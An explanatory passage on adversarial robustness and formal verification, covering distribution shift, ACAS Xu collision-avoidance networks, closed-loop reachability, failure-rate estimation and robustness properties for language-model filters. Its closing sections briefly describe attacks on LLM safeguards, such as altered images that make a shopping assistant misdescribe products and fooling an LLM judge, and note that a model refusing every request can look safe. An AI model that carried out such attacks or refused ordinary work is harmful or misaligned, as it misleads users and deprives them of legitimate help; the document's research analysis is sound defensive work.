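The expected value comes from a line fitted to a group of networks. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network with standard adversarial training scored 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.6% on average under the shifts. Their line predicted 65.7%, so the network's effective robustness was −1.1 points. This result depends on which networks the line is fitted to. Most of theirs had robust training, so the figure doesn't measure how this network compares with ordinary ones.

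They also tested CARD-Deck and PLAT, two methods that led RobustBench's separate ranking for common corruptions. Their ordinary accuracies under the shifts were 83.5% and 80.3%, which is 5.4 and 4.0 points above the line, but their robust accuracies at 8/255 were only 1.0% and 0.1%. Methods that improve accuracy under a shift can therefore leave a model with almost no robustness inside the ball.

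### New photographs

Artificial corruptions start from the original test images. A more realistic test uses separately collected photographs, taken with different cameras, backgrounds and viewpoints. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that worked against artificial changes gave "little to no consistent improvements on real data". Training on 1,000 times as much data didn't come close to closing the accuracy gap either. The paper recommends controlling for ordinary accuracy in every such comparison.

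That conclusion concerns the accuracy of networks available in 2020 when no one is attacking them. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the shifted images under attack. For each data set, they used four collections of new images and the 15 corruptions, and gave the two groups equal weight. They kept the attacks at the radius used in training. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for L-infinity networks on CIFAR-10, 20 for L2 networks on CIFAR-10 and 27 for L-infinity networks on ImageNet.

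Some shifts reduced robust accuracy much more than the average shift did. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 30 points in fog, 32 at low contrast and 38 on CIFAR10-R, a collection of artistic and other unusual depictions of the same objects. Gaussian noise lowered robust accuracy by 9 points on average across networks, but by 46 points for one network.

Each extra point of robust accuracy on the original benchmark seems to add about 0.7 points on shifted images. Li and colleagues conclude that progress on the benchmark brings diminishing returns, because they observe that the most robust networks lose the most under a shift. The absolute losses support this, but a network with more robust accuracy has more to lose. The leading CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, keeping 63% of its score, while a much weaker one fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, keeping 58%.

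Li and colleagues extended such lines to estimate how a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original test set would do under these shifts. With L-infinity training, it would reach about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These upper limits are rough because they are extrapolated well beyond any network tested, and they assume that training methods stay much the same. For ImageNet in fog, the line is so flat that ten more points of robust accuracy on ordinary photographs would add only one point on foggy ones.

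### Do the rankings hold?

Croce and colleagues had already examined how robust networks perform under distribution shift and found a straight-line relationship. Li and colleagues argue that this result, based on 39 CIFAR-10 networks and three shifts, is too narrow a basis for predictions. In Li and colleagues' larger study, robust accuracy on the original images accounted for more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy under most of the shifts.

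That figure covers networks of very different quality, but a company usually chooses among the best few. The relationship was weaker for noise, fog, low contrast and CIFAR10-R, and it weakened further when Li and colleagues removed the poorer networks. When they averaged the results for shifted images and new attacks, the network in 22nd place dropped to 57th because it performed very badly on noisy images. Another rose from 70th to third because it resisted new attacks unusually well.

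Robust accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on shifted images when nobody is attacking. Li and colleagues compared robust accuracy on the original images with ordinary accuracy on shifted ones, and found no clear correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet. An operator who is mainly worried about fog or a new camera should therefore compare models by ordinary accuracy, ideally on images from the place where the system will be used.

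Labelling such images is expensive, but it may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust networks gave the same answer to attacked images. Agreement on the original CIFAR-10 images predicted agreement on a newly collected set almost perfectly. An existing method uses this kind of relationship to estimate accuracy without labels, and Li and colleagues concluded that it should also work for robust accuracy.

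### Learning new tasks

The most favourable evidence for robust training comes from transfer learning, in which engineers take a network trained on one task and adapt it to another. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 new classification tasks and on detecting and outlining objects. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet.

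The robust networks' lower starting accuracy can't explain this result, since it would normally be a disadvantage. Robust training may discourage a network from relying on fragile patterns that are useful only in the original data set. But the adapted networks were trained on examples of the new task, whereas a network driving a car isn't retrained when fog appears. The result also covers only how well the networks perform the new tasks, not whether they remain robust to attacks.

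### What one benchmark score predicts

The networks tested by Li and colleagues give a rough idea of what to expect elsewhere from the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison, which scored 75.28% under attack:

- Under the same attack on corrupted or newly collected images, its robust accuracy would be about 48% on average, and probably much lower in fog or at low contrast.
- Against their six new attacks on the original images, it would average somewhere near 38%. This estimate is less certain, because one network with a benchmark score of only 53.8% reached 46.2%.
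- With no attacker, it would label about 76% or 77% of the shifted images correctly. This estimate comes from its ordinary accuracy, since its robust accuracy is little help.

The score predicts almost nothing about how the network handles the worst rotation or shift, which would need separate training and testing. None of these estimates comes from a deployed system, where several changes may occur together and the images may differ from every dataset researchers have tried.

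## Does a stable label make the whole system safe?

The results so far concern labels, but harm depends on what a system does with them. Local robustness is neither sufficient nor necessary for safe behaviour.

A stable label doesn't make the whole system safe, because the label can be dangerously wrong. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, and still misses them after any change of up to 8/255 to each pixel. The detector is locally robust at that image, but the car doesn't brake for the pedestrian.

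A stable label isn't necessary for safety either, because an unstable label can be harmless. If a photo album's classifier switches between "Norfolk terrier" and "Norwich terrier", it fails the property but hurts nobody. The same can be true in a system where safety matters. If a car brakes equally hard for cyclists and pedestrians, switching between those two labels doesn't change how it brakes.

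### What the property leaves out

The property treats every change of label as equally bad. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that mistaking a red traffic light for a green one is a safety problem, while the opposite mistake only affects performance. Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, considers a network that helps decide whether an aircraft should land or go around. An unnecessary second approach wastes time and fuel, but landing on a runway that is too short can kill people.

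The property also concerns a single input, but a car's camera takes many pictures of the same sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of a published attack and a stop-sign detector. They printed the altered signs, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and used those rates in a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. The most effective attack succeeded 71.2% of the time against the detector alone. None of the five made the car run the stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

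The attacks failed because they were least effective at the distances where the car had to detect the sign in order to stop in time. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracking software had registered the sign in time. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and how large the sign appears as the car approaches, which raised the rate of violations by about 70 percentage points. A detector's score alone, good or bad, is therefore a poor guide to what the car will do. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a lack of research into why some attacks on a network never affect the vehicle.

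Other sensors can make up for a classifier's mistakes. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are independent, they both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. Anything that affects both at once, such as a shared power failure, breaks the assumption of independence.

Safety also depends on what the system does when the classifier gives no answer. A classifier like the one Leino and colleagues built abstains when it can't certify its answer, so the rest of the system needs a safe fallback. An aircraft in flight can't slow down and stop as a car can.

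Finally, the property does not cover feedback. A controller's output changes the system's position and speed, which determine the next input. Research on aircraft collision avoidance shows why feedback matters.

### ACAS Xu: stable advice and suitable advice

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design stored the advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together these networks need less than 3 megabytes. The studies below concern an early prototype of these networks.

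Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest.

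*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a verifier and used it to test two kinds of property. The first was the epsilon-ball property, which it checked at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, the network's advice stayed the same throughout a ball of radius 0.1. At the other two, the advice could change within a radius of 0.05 but not within 0.025. These results don't show whether the advice was good.

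The second kind of property describes a situation and the advice that suits it. In one such situation, the intruder is "distant" and much slower. According to the documentation for CAISAR, a verification tool, the conditions include that the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and that the aircraft receiving the advice is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The table shows some of the results.

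| Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, and four ran out of time |
| Similar to the first | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for one network, with counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
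| Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for the one network tested |

A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would have the epsilon-ball property everywhere but fail the third requirement. A network could also meet that requirement without having the property everywhere, for example if it switched between "weak left" and "strong left" within a small ball.

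Behavioural properties depend on the judgement of the people who write them. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable because the networks were designed around a table that tends to repeat its previous advice, which may have been a turn. The counterexample in the last row was a real departure from the table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

Even a network that met every requirement in the table could let two aircraft collide, because each requirement covers a single decision. Suppose a network switches between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. It always outputs a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, so it meets the third requirement. But the aircraft's heading never changes by more than three degrees, so the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. To find this kind of failure, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which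 the network and the aircraft affect each other over time.

### Reachability analysis, step by step

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system could get into. The usual version works forwards:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's outputs over the whole set, using methods like those for proving local robustness.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute every state that those outputs could lead to by the time of the next decision.
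4. Check whether any of these states is unsafe. If not, repeat the process from the new set.

Suppose a car is 10 to 12 metres from a wall, and each second its controller sets a speed that covers half the remaining distance in that second. The car is 5 to 6 metres away after one second, 2.5 to 3 metres after two, and never reaches the wall.

A verifier that uses interval bounds may fail to prove this, because it combines the shortest distance, 10 metres, with the highest speed, 6 metres per second. Its bounds put the car 4 to 7 metres away after one second. Each step starts from the previous overestimate and widens it, so the second step gives 0.5 to 5 metres and the third gives −2 to 4.75 metres, which includes a crash.

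Splitting the starting range into 10–11 and 11–12 metres narrows the first result to 4.5–6.5 metres, and using linear bounds can also narrow it. Both methods take more computation, and a real system may have a dozen quantities to track instead of one.

### Near-collisions with perfect sensors

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions. They also rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Many similar situations then produced the same input, so they could run the networks on each rounded input instead of bounding the networks' outputs.

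1. They took every situation in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided these situations into 1,267,200 small sets.
2. For each set, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on these earlier situations and kept only the ones in which the networks gave the advice that led to the near-collision.
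4. They repeated this until no earlier situations remained, which ruled out that near-collision, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In the second case, they had found a complete path from an ordinary starting point to a near-collision.
5. They replayed the path without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they could round more finely and search again.

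The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found near-collisions when the system used the original, unrounded networks, usually in less than a minute.

In one case, the networks ordered a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the slower aircraft couldn't get clear in time. Increasing the system's range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. The near-collision would not have happened without their advice.

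A third case shows a weakness of the epsilon-ball itself. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both angles mean "directly behind", and Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause. The two inputs describe almost the same situation but lie at opposite ends of the numerical range, so a small ball around one doesn't contain the other. A network could be locally robust at both and still give contradictory advice for them.

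Random testing would probably have missed most of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at a constant altitude, repeated the test 100 times, and found an average of 17 near-collisions per test. In another 100 tests, with the vertical separation shrinking, the average was 0.07. The aircraft receiving advice never flew faster than 452.3 feet per second in the constant-altitude near-collisions, but the backward search found a near-collision at 881.6 feet per second. The simulations covered the operating range evenly, so they don't measure how often near-collisions would happen in real traffic.

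Bak and Tran proved safety only for the rounded version of the system, with the aircraft receiving advice flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. When they used the original networks, they found a near-collision at 964.1 feet per second.

### How large a system can the tools handle?

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition whose categories include closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report how four tools did on 12 problems, including cruise control, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking. No network had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The single-network competition that Kaulen and colleagues reported on included far larger networks.

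The 12 problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones as they had then, though one tool became much faster. No tool could verify that the spacecraft stays within its speed limit for the full range of starting states.

One problem shows how much can depend on what happens after the network gives its advice. An aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and descending towards it. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at every one-second check for ten seconds. The pilot chooses from a few permitted accelerations after each piece of advice. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, analysed a pilot who always chooses the middle one and another who always chooses the worst:

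| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks meet the requirement with one pilot and violate it with the other. The violations at the two higher speeds don't show that the networks gave bad advice, because better advice couldn't have helped an aircraft that started 129 feet above the intruder. Even with the strongest permitted upward acceleration, about 10.7 feet per second squared, an aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds.

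The competition also offers some evidence for robust training. In one problem, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained with a form of adversarial training. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the adversarially trained controller. Since CORA proved both controllers safe, the benefit here was an easier proof rather than safer behaviour.

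A controller labelled "more robust" can still fail. All three tools that tried the double-pendulum problem found that the "more robust" controller violated its requirement, and two of them proved that the "less robust" controller met its own. The comparison is not entirely fair because the "more robust" controller had to keep the pendulum within tighter limits, though for a shorter time.

### A gliding drone

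In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of verification on the same system. They designed a controller for a simulated drone a few centimetres across, modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass, and the network is meant to keep it close to a straight, sloping flight path.

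Ideally, they would have proved that the drone always gets close to the path and stays there, wherever it starts. No available tool could do this. CORA can follow the drone's motion but only for a limited time, while Marabou, which verifies single networks, can't handle equations of motion. Kessler and his co-authors therefore checked five properties of the network with Marabou and one property of the whole flight with CORA. They compared a network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training:

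| Requirement | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the path | Proved only at 46 units or more | Proved only at 30 units or more |
| Pitch up when far below the path | Proved only at 42 units or more | Proved only at 42 units or more |
| Steer moderately when near the path at a medium pitch | Failed | Failed |
| Pitch up when just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly | Proved | Proved |
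| Change the output by at most 0.01 when inputs change by up to 0.001 | Proved at 17.0% of training points | Proved at 23.9% of training points |
| Be within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds | Not proved | Proved |

The training flights covered about 41 units horizontally, so the first two guarantees apply only when the drone is far off course. Kessler and colleagues call the guaranteed region too wide to be useful.

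The last requirement comes closest to what people want from the drone. Adversarial training seems to have made a large difference on it, although the two networks' local robustness scores were fairly similar. The researchers caution that the adversarially trained network may simply have learned to fly better. CORA also overestimates where the drone could go, so the lack of a proof for the other network doesn't mean it would miss the path.

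Even the successful proof covers only a range of starting heights, with the drone's other five starting values fixed. Some of these calculations took more than eight hours, although the network had only 11 hidden neurons. The main obstacle was the complexity of the aerodynamics, so a smaller network wouldn't have helped much.

### From local checks to a failure rate

When a complete proof is out of reach, engineers may want to estimate how often a system will fail. Zhao and colleagues do this for a classifier by dividing its possible inputs into small regions and weighting each region by how often it occurs in use:

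overall failure rate = sum over all regions of (share of inputs in the region × failure rate in the region).

Engineers call the pattern of inputs in actual use the operational profile. Suppose 99% of inputs come from ordinary conditions, where the classifier fails 0.01% of the time, and 1% come from unusual conditions, where it fails 5% of the time. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000599,

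or about 0.06%. The rare conditions cause 83% of the failures. If they become twice as common, the overall rate rises to about 0.11%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

Zhao and his co-authors measure local robustness as the failure rate in each region. They make the regions smaller than the distance between classes, so that each should have only one true label. They then test random inputs from each region and count how many get the wrong label. Unlike the epsilon-ball property, this measure counts a stable label as a failure if it is wrong, so a classifier that always answers "dog" fails wherever the true label is something else. A single misclassified input also raises a region's failure rate only slightly, instead of failing the whole region.

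Weighting lowered the average failure rate across the regions from 10.7% to 3.7% for an MNIST network, but only from 23.8% to 23.4% for a CIFAR-10 network. Images have too many dimensions for the full method, so the researchers first compressed them to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most common regions.

A formal proof can replace the random tests. If a proof covers 90% of a region, engineers can cautiously assume that the classifier fails everywhere in the other 10%. This works with two or three input variables but not with images. An image has so many variables that even a ball nine-tenths as wide as the region fills almost none of it, so the cautious estimate would be a failure rate of nearly 100%.

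The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The available data match the inputs in actual use. Zhao and colleagues admit that this is often false, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of each class.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each region and share one true label.
- Errors in the estimates for different regions are independent, and so are successive inputs. Consecutive frames from a camera are not.
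- The classifier does better than random guessing in every region.

The last assumption is the most troubling because, where a region contains no labelled data, the method treats the classifier's most common answer there as correct. If a detector consistently misses pedestrians in such a region, the method scores it as perfect there. Zhao and his co-authors acknowledge that these regions need another approach, such as asking people to label some of the inputs.

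Testers can also use the operational profile to decide where to look for failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that finding adversarial examples that rarely occur in use does little to improve a system's reliability. This is true for accidents but not for attacks. A failure rate measures harm only if engineers count dangerous mistakes separately or weight each mistake by its severity.

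### When a local guarantee supports a safety argument

A proof of local robustness can help show that a whole system is safe if engineers know how inaccurate the sensors can be. Suppose every reading is within ε of the true value. If the network gives the same advice throughout the ε-ball around the reading, it gives the advice it would have given with perfect sensors. If this were true at every decision, the aircraft would fly exactly as it would with perfect sensors, and a safety proof that assumed perfect sensors would still apply.

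Local robustness can't hold at every input, because the controller's output has to change somewhere. Suppose a car brakes when its sensor measures less than 30 metres to an obstacle, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 1 metre. At a reading of 30.5 metres, the 1-metre ball includes some distances at which the car would brake and some at which it wouldn't, so the controller isn't locally robust there. But the car will start to brake by the time the obstacle is 29 metres away, apart from a short delay between readings. If it needs 20 metres to stop, it is safe whether or not sensor error delays the braking.

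A sound argument therefore has to establish four things:

- The sensor error never exceeds ε, under the same norm that the proof uses.
- The check covers every reading that could occur, not just a sample. The system could also check each reading as it arrives, but then it needs a safe fallback for readings that fail.
- Wherever the advice can vary within a ball, every option in that ball is safe.
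- The system is safe with perfect sensors, which takes a closed-loop analysis with a realistic model of the vehicle, its delays and any human operator.

The first condition is realistic for a thoroughly tested distance sensor. It is much harder to meet for a camera, because rain or dirt on the lens can change pixels by far more than 8/255. Some researchers describe such changes with generative models of camera images, which a later section covers.

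## What becomes of the property in language models?

The epsilon-ball property requires an input that can change by tiny amounts and an output that is one label from a fixed list. A large language model (LLM) has neither, because its input and output are both text.

The smallest possible change to a text is one character, and a small edit can reverse the meaning. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a medical query, "pain when straightening knee", which becomes "no pain when straightening knee" with the addition of one word. A ball wide enough to include harmless rewordings may therefore also include texts with the opposite meaning.

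Outputs are also harder to compare. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally good answers to the same question, so requiring identical text would count harmless variation as failure. The property also does not cover whether the model should have answered, so a model that gave the same dangerous answer to every wording of a request would satisfy it. Much of the harm that developers worry about comes from correct answers to requests the model should have declined.

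Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, trace the difficulty to what counts as an attack. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog doesn't fool an image classifier, because the right label changes too, so researchers had to limit how much an attack could change the image. A dangerous answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no natural prompt on which to centre a ball.

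Part of the property still applies to language models. If a model declines a request, it should also decline the same request with a typing error. The property also suits text classifiers, such as a filter that decides which questions reach an LLM, and most attempts to define an epsilon-ball for text have been for these classifiers.

### Lists of permitted changes

One option is to replace the ball with a list of edits that shouldn't change the model's answer. Suppose a question has 100 letters, and a typing slip can replace each with one of about five neighbouring letters on the keyboard. There are then about 500 versions with one slip, 124,000 with two and 20 million with three. Running a classifier on every version with one slip proves that no single slip changes its answer to that question. The same check is infeasible for images, because the ball around an image contains far too many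 other images.

If each of the 20 words in a sentence has four permitted synonyms, the sentence has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. Verifiers handle these with interval bounds. A language network first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The verifier draws a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms, then calculates bounds on the network's scores over all the boxes together. A successful proof covers every combination of synonyms, but the proof can fail because the boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word.

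Someone still has to decide which substitutions preserve the label. Casadio and colleagues cite work on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where replacing "good" with "best" can change the right answer, although the same substitution would hardly matter in a film review.

They also describe a method that checks for the opposite fault by proving that deleting words from a classifier's input doesn't make the classifier more confident. A classifier that does become more confident is probably ignoring most of the sentence, which is how invariance errors arise.

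### Smoothing by random deletion

Randomized smoothing can work on text if random deletion takes the place of Gaussian noise. Suppose a program makes many copies of a text, deletes each word with probability 0.9, classifies what remains and returns the most common label. If an attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear from a copy with probability 0.9ʳ, and the attack then has no effect on that copy. The attack can therefore reduce the winning label's share of the vote by at most

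1 − 0.9ʳ.

For two words this is 0.19, so a label with more than 69% of the vote keeps its majority. For six words, the label needs about 97%, and for seven, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

This guarantee holds whichever words the attacker chooses, so it covers changes that reverse the meaning. If the only difference between praise and criticism is the word "not", a certificate for one changed word guarantees that the classifier gives both versions the same label. Deletion works better on a long review in which most sentences express the same opinion than on a short question in which every word matters.

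Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. The text-smoothing methods that Casadio and colleagues survey classify between 5,000 and about 30,000 noisy copies of each text, though most of these methods use other kinds of noise.

### The embedding gap

Another approach puts a ball around the embedding of a word or a whole sentence. Embeddings are lists of numbers, so existing verifiers can analyse them. But most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, and they use the same term when sentences with different meanings have embeddings that are close together.

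They measured the gap on two data sets. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, clearly or ambiguously, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other contains 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. They represented each sentence as 30 numbers and trained a small network on each data set to recognise the questions that need special handling. Both networks classified about 94% of the test sentences correctly.

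Casadio and colleagues then drew a region around each relevant training sentence and tried to prove that the network labelled every point in it correctly. They also generated rewordings of those sentences, with typing errors, missing words and other changes, and counted how many fell inside any of the regions. The last row of the table replaces the L-infinity ball, which is a cube, with boxes fitted around a sentence and several of its rewordings. The proofs in the table come from ERAN, a fast verifier that can be inconclusive.

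| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have a high proof rate, but the medical ones contain just 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Larger cubes contain many more, but ERAN could prove hardly any of them. The fitted boxes contain more rewordings than cubes of similar volume, and a larger share of them can be proved. Marabou, a slower and more exact verifier, proved 11.69% of the boxes for robot questions and 61.57% for medical queries. Adversarial training inside the boxes raised these figures to 45.12% and 82.24%.

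The table counts rewordings in every region, proved or not. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only rewordings inside boxes that Marabou had proved. For their best networks, these boxes contained 21.65% of the robot rewordings and 70.60% of the medical ones. Those figures are close to the shares of boxes proved, 21.89% and 73.47%, probably because they drew the boxes around the same kinds of rewordings of the same sentences, so each proved box contained the rewordings of its own sentence. The results are weak evidence of how many questions from new users would fall inside the proved boxes.

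A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. For example, a language model rephrased a question about whether the user was talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. Casadio and colleagues searched the proved boxes for sentences from the wrong class and found them in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes, but the search covered only rewordings of sentences that had been in the wrong class from the start. Two people checked 50 of the language model's rephrasings from the robot data and judged that 20% and 24%, respectively, no longer deserved their label. A box fitted around such a rephrasing contains it by design, so the proof guarantees the wrong answer for it.

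Training in embedding space still made the classifiers more useful. On reworded test sentences, the network detected 94.66% of robot questions, up from 71.86%, and 95.17% of medical queries, up from 89.64%. It also raised more false alarms. Of the sentences it flagged as robot questions, 81.25% were correctly flagged, down from 94.77%. That may be a good trade for a safety filter, since a needless warning usually does less harm than a missed question.

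### What a proof about a filter covers

The annual verification competition includes safeNLP, a benchmark based on this work. Kaulen and colleagues report that its two networks each have 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters. It has 1,080 problems, each with a 20-second limit. In each problem, the verifier must prove that a network gives the "positive" label, meaning a robot question or a medical query, to every point in one 30-dimensional box.

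A proof of this kind doesn't cover the language model that produces the embeddings or the LLM that writes the reply. A slight rewording could move a question's embedding out of the box, and the proof doesn't establish where it would land. Casadio and colleagues propose placing the small network in front of an LLM to redirect sensitive questions to a simpler system with fixed rules.

For questions inside the boxes, though, the operator may not need the network. A program can easily check whether a question's embedding lies in a box and flag the question if it does. This rule would give the same guarantee without a neural network or a verifier. The network is useful mainly for questions outside the boxes, where the proofs don't apply. Casadio and colleagues sensibly recommend using both the rule and the network, but the proofs then add little to what the boxes already provide.

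### Proofs for larger models

The survey by Casadio and colleagues shows how quickly the guarantees weaken as models grow. Each size given is the order of magnitude of the largest model of its kind.

| What may change | Largest model | Parameters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence embedding, within a box | Small classifier | 10,000 | Proof for the classifier only |
| Words or characters, from a list | Small text networks | 100,000 | Proof, but the bounds are loose |
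| Word embeddings, within a ball | Transformer | 1 million | Proof, but few points in the ball are words |
| Words, with smoothing | Transformer | 1 billion | A stated level of confidence, for the smoothed classifier |

All of these results concern classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. None establishes anything about text that an LLM writes.

Transformers, the networks behind current LLMs, are also hard to certify because they use attention. An ordinary layer applies the same weights to every input, which limits how much it can amplify a small change, whereas the weights in attention depend partly on the input. Each token, a word or part of a word, receives a weighted average of values from all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens.

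A tiny example shows why this has no finite Lipschitz constant. Take two tokens that are single numbers, a and t, and set all the learned weights to 1. The new value of the first token is

s × a + (1 − s) × t, where s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(a − t))).

When a is 0, this value changes with a at a rate of 1/2 + t²/4. The rate is 1.5 if t is 2, 25.5 if t is 10, and about 2,500 if t is 100. Since t can be any size, the rate has no upper bound across inputs.

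A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by such a limit, so it can't certify any radius for a standard transformer. But within a small ball the rate is finite, and a verifier can bound it there. This is how α,β-CROWN can prove local robustness at some images for the competition's small vision transformers, which have two or three layers.

Brau and colleagues describe several attempts to limit how much attention can magnify a change in its input. One replaces the products between tokens with squared distances, which gives a finite limit, but the limit rises as the text gets longer. Another design also replaces the step that rescales each token, because that step can magnify differences without limit when a token's values are almost equal. In 2026 they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. They consider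 the modified designs more useful for keeping training stable than for certification.

### When the model also reads images

Many LLMs accept images, and for these the epsilon-ball can again be defined over pixels. An image encoder converts the picture into embeddings, which the language model processes together with the text. If the model's output is restricted to "yes" or "no", local robustness applies as it does to any classifier.

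When a model outputs free text, whoever writes the specification must decide what about the output has to stay the same within the epsilon-ball. Requiring identical wording is too strict, since "a dog on grass" and "a dog on a lawn" may both be right. Requiring identical meaning is closer to what people want, but nobody can write it as limits on a network's scores. The specification could instead require only that the answer be harmless, but that should hold for every image, not just those near a particular photograph.

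The epsilon-ball makes most sense when the attacker and the user are different people. Suppose a seller alters a product photograph so that a shopper's assistant misdescribes it. The seller wants the picture to look normal to the shopper, and so has reason to keep the change small. A user trying to get around a model's safeguards has no such reason and can upload any picture.

Developers can train the encoder adversarially, so that small changes to the pixels hardly affect the embeddings. This doesn't guarantee a stable answer, because the language model's attention layers may magnify whatever difference remains. Results for image classifiers also suggest that such training gives only limited protection against other kinds of change and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The training could also make a model's descriptions of ordinary photographs worse, so developers would need to test the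 complete model's answers, both with and without attacks.

Developers can also train an LLM against harmful changes to its internal numbers, instead of searching for harmful wordings. Rando and colleagues include this among defences whose security nobody can state precisely. They cite later tests showing that the original evaluations of some of these defences were too optimistic. The filters that Casadio and colleagues trained became better at catching reworded questions, but each had only one narrow task and two possible labels.

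### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate:

- Defining the problem is harder because "harmful" has no formal meaning and attackers may submit any text. Some threat models even let them retrain the model. A ban on every prompt that produces harmful text would also cover a request to repeat a harmful passage, which reveals no new weakness.
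- Solving it is harder because text changes in jumps, so gradients are a poor guide to better attacks. In early 2025, attacks devised by people still outperformed automated ones. Developers who can't search automatically for the worst case can't train against it either.
- Evaluating a solution is harder because researchers often use another LLM to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it. If a defence uses a similar filter, it may score well simply because it shares the judge's blind spots. A model that refuses every request also looks safe unless someone measures how useful it is.

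Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

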